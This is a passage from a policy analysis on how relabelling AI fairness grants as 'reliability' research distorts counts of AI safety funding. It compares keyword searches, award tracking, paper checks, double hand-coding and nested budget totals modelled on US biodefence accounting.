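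Suppose an agency funds 20 fairness grants and 30 robustness grants, each worth $500,000. It terminates five of the fairness grants. Ten other fairness teams rewrite their abstracts to describe reliability research but continue the same work. The team behind the lending method, for instance, now promises "reliable predictions across customer segments". The remaining five teams leave their abstracts unchanged.

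| Measure | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money for the original 20 fairness projects | $10 million | $7.5 million | −25% |
| Grants that a keyword search finds for fairness | 20 | 5 | −75% |
| Grants counted as robustness | 30 | 40 | +33% |
| Fairness and robustness grants together | 50 | 45 | −10% |

Present-harm advocates who relied on the keyword search would announce that the agency had cut fairness research by three-quarters. An official could then embarrass them by naming 15 projects that are still funded. The advocates might also conclude that the agency had moved fairness money to robustness, and blame the people who lobby for frontier-risk research, even though no money moved between the two fields.

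Supporters of frontier-risk funding could make the opposite mistake. If they use robustness grants as a rough guide to technical safety work, they will see a rise of a third and may think the agency has begun to share their concerns. But the ten extra grants pay for work on things like lending software, and the agency has funded no new robustness research. A budget official could still quote the rise when refusing supporters money for testing advanced models.

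The assumption that the ten teams carry on unchanged is probably too optimistic, given what happened in health and economics. If all ten had really switched to reliability research, the agency would have lost 75% of its fairness research, and the keyword count would have been right. If five had switched, the loss would be 50%. The abstracts alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

### Following the same awards

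An award usually keeps its number when its abstract changes, so a researcher can use the number to check whether each of the 20 projects still receives money. This would show that five of them, or 25%, lost their funding. A list of terminations such as Grant Witness's would identify those five but not the ten projects whose descriptions changed.

The main difficulty is keeping the old text. NIH's current public record doesn't preserve earlier summaries or the dates of edits, and Xie and colleagues could make their comparison only because yearly files survived. Repeating the comparison for AI requires copies of NSF abstracts from before 2025. The Federation published its sample of grants and how it sorted each one, which would be a useful start, but the newest grants in the sample date from fiscal 2022, and many will have ended on schedule.

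This method also becomes less useful every year because it can't cover new grants. Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* describes a text-scanning tool that NIH introduced for applications and progress reports. An employee said that if the tool flagged "diverse perspectives", staff had to justify the word or the researcher had to write something like "various perspectives". Applicants who know this will avoid the word from the start, so there will be no earlier version to compare. The original wording of edited summaries also doesn't seem to return quickly. Of 200 summaries that had dropped a population's name, only three had restored it in the fiscal 2026 records available by the end of September.

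### Checking the papers

Research papers can show what a team did after it rewrote its grant abstract. They often list the number of the grant that funded them, as the microfinance paper at the start of this report does. A paper that compares refusal rates between ethnic groups is about fairness even if its title uses the word "reliability". But someone has to read the methods and results to know what a paper is about, and a grant may produce no paper for years.

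Papers published after a project receives funding can also describe work done before the change. In the random sample of 50 health projects, nine had published research in 2025 or 2026 that met the category's definition. Eight of the nine reported work done before 2025, and the ninth gave no dates. Rohner and colleagues reduced the delay by using working papers, which economists release before peer review. Many AI researchers also release papers before peer review, so the delay should be shorter in AI than in medicine.

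Researchers also face pressure to change the wording of their papers. Hyrynsalmi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research*, describe a US-based journal whose editor asked European authors to tone down a paper on diversity, for example by replacing "ensuring diversity" with "ensuring accuracy". They refused and published elsewhere. Hyrynsalmi and colleagues also report that Google Scholar found about 33,000 software engineering papers related to diversity in 2025, down from about 36,700 in 2024, and they take this as evidence that researchers changed direction. The drop is weak evidence, because a search can't show whether researchers changed their topics or only their wording, and Google Scholar's totals are approximate.

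Counting AI papers by subject raises the same problem of definitions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract, giving each paper only one main class: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. A fairness paper rewritten around reliability would move from ethics to reliability and explainability, not to safety. Under the Federation's scheme, a grant reworded in the same way would stay within trustworthy AI. Silva and Oduro call the definitions their "main design decision", and any comparison over time would have to keep those definitions fixed.

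### Two readers for every abstract

A person who reads the whole abstract may recognise that "customer segments" means ethnic groups, which a keyword search would miss. If two people classify every grant separately, comparing their answers also shows how much the result depends on their judgement. This is practical for a sample. If each abstract took five minutes, two people could classify the Federation's 500 awards in about 80 hours of combined work, plus time to settle disagreements.

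Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. When two of the NIH preprint's reviewers judged whether 50 projects were still doing relevant work, they agreed on 42, or 84%. But both answered "yes" so often that they would have agreed on about 78% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.26, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewers agreed on 58 of 60 projects when judging whether each had met the category's definition in 2024, and kappa was 0.84. People apparently agree much more easily on what an old summary describes than on what a team is doing now.

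Even careful readers would have excluded 63 of the 70 edited NIH summaries if they had seen only the new versions, because the information needed to include those 63 was missing. The software also excluded most of the 70. Hand coding therefore works best on the old abstracts, with readers who don't know which grants later changed.

### Publishing several totals

A government could also publish three nested totals. The smallest would be a narrow count, the next would add other work on robustness and interpretability, and the largest would also include fairness and privacy. In the invented example, redescribing ten grants raises the middle total but doesn't change the largest, which falls only by the $2.5 million for the five grants the agency cut. This works only while the new description stays inside the broad definition. If a team rewrites its abstract as research on "customer analytics",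 its grant no longer counts toward any of the three totals.

US biodefence spending offers a precedent. Sell and Watson (2013) found that the federal budget for fiscal 2014 contained $6.69 billion for civilian biodefence, of which $5.86 billion was for programmes that also had other goals and $835 million was for programmes solely for biodefence. Counting only the programmes solely for biodefence would therefore give an eighth of the total. Robustness research is similarly hard to classify, since one project may help with both wildlife cameras and advanced models.

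Such a series takes sustained work. Sell and Watson drew on nine earlier articles, and by the fiscal 2018 budget the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was publishing its fourteenth annual analysis. For years outsiders had to do this work because the government didn't. In *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense complained that the White House budget office provided no analysis of biodefence spending across the government. Congress later required one every year from fiscal 2023, in a law that also defines biodefence for the purpose (quoted in Office of Management and Budget, 2023). Under a similar law for AI safety, Congress would have to choose the definitions, which could take longer than adding up the spending.

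Publishing a list of fairness grants would make them easier to find and cut, as any separate label would. The government could publish only the totals, but then nobody outside government could check them.

Politicians would probably still quote whichever total suited them, though nobody seems to have studied which biodefence figures they quote. Even analysts put the biggest number first. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) opens with the overall cut and then the full $13.6 billion request. An academic article, *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, mentions about $79 billion of investment in "civilian biodefense research" since 2001 without separating programmes that also had other goals.

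A minister who wants to look generous would presumably cite the broad total for AI safety spending, and an opponent the narrow one. Nested totals would at least let a journalist find both in the same table. They would help more if the government recalculated the previous year's figures whenever it changed a definition. A minister could then no longer make AI safety spending appear to double by adding fairness grants to only one of the two years. Someone would still need to check the classifications, because climate donors already had to separate main aims from secondary ones and overclaimed on both.
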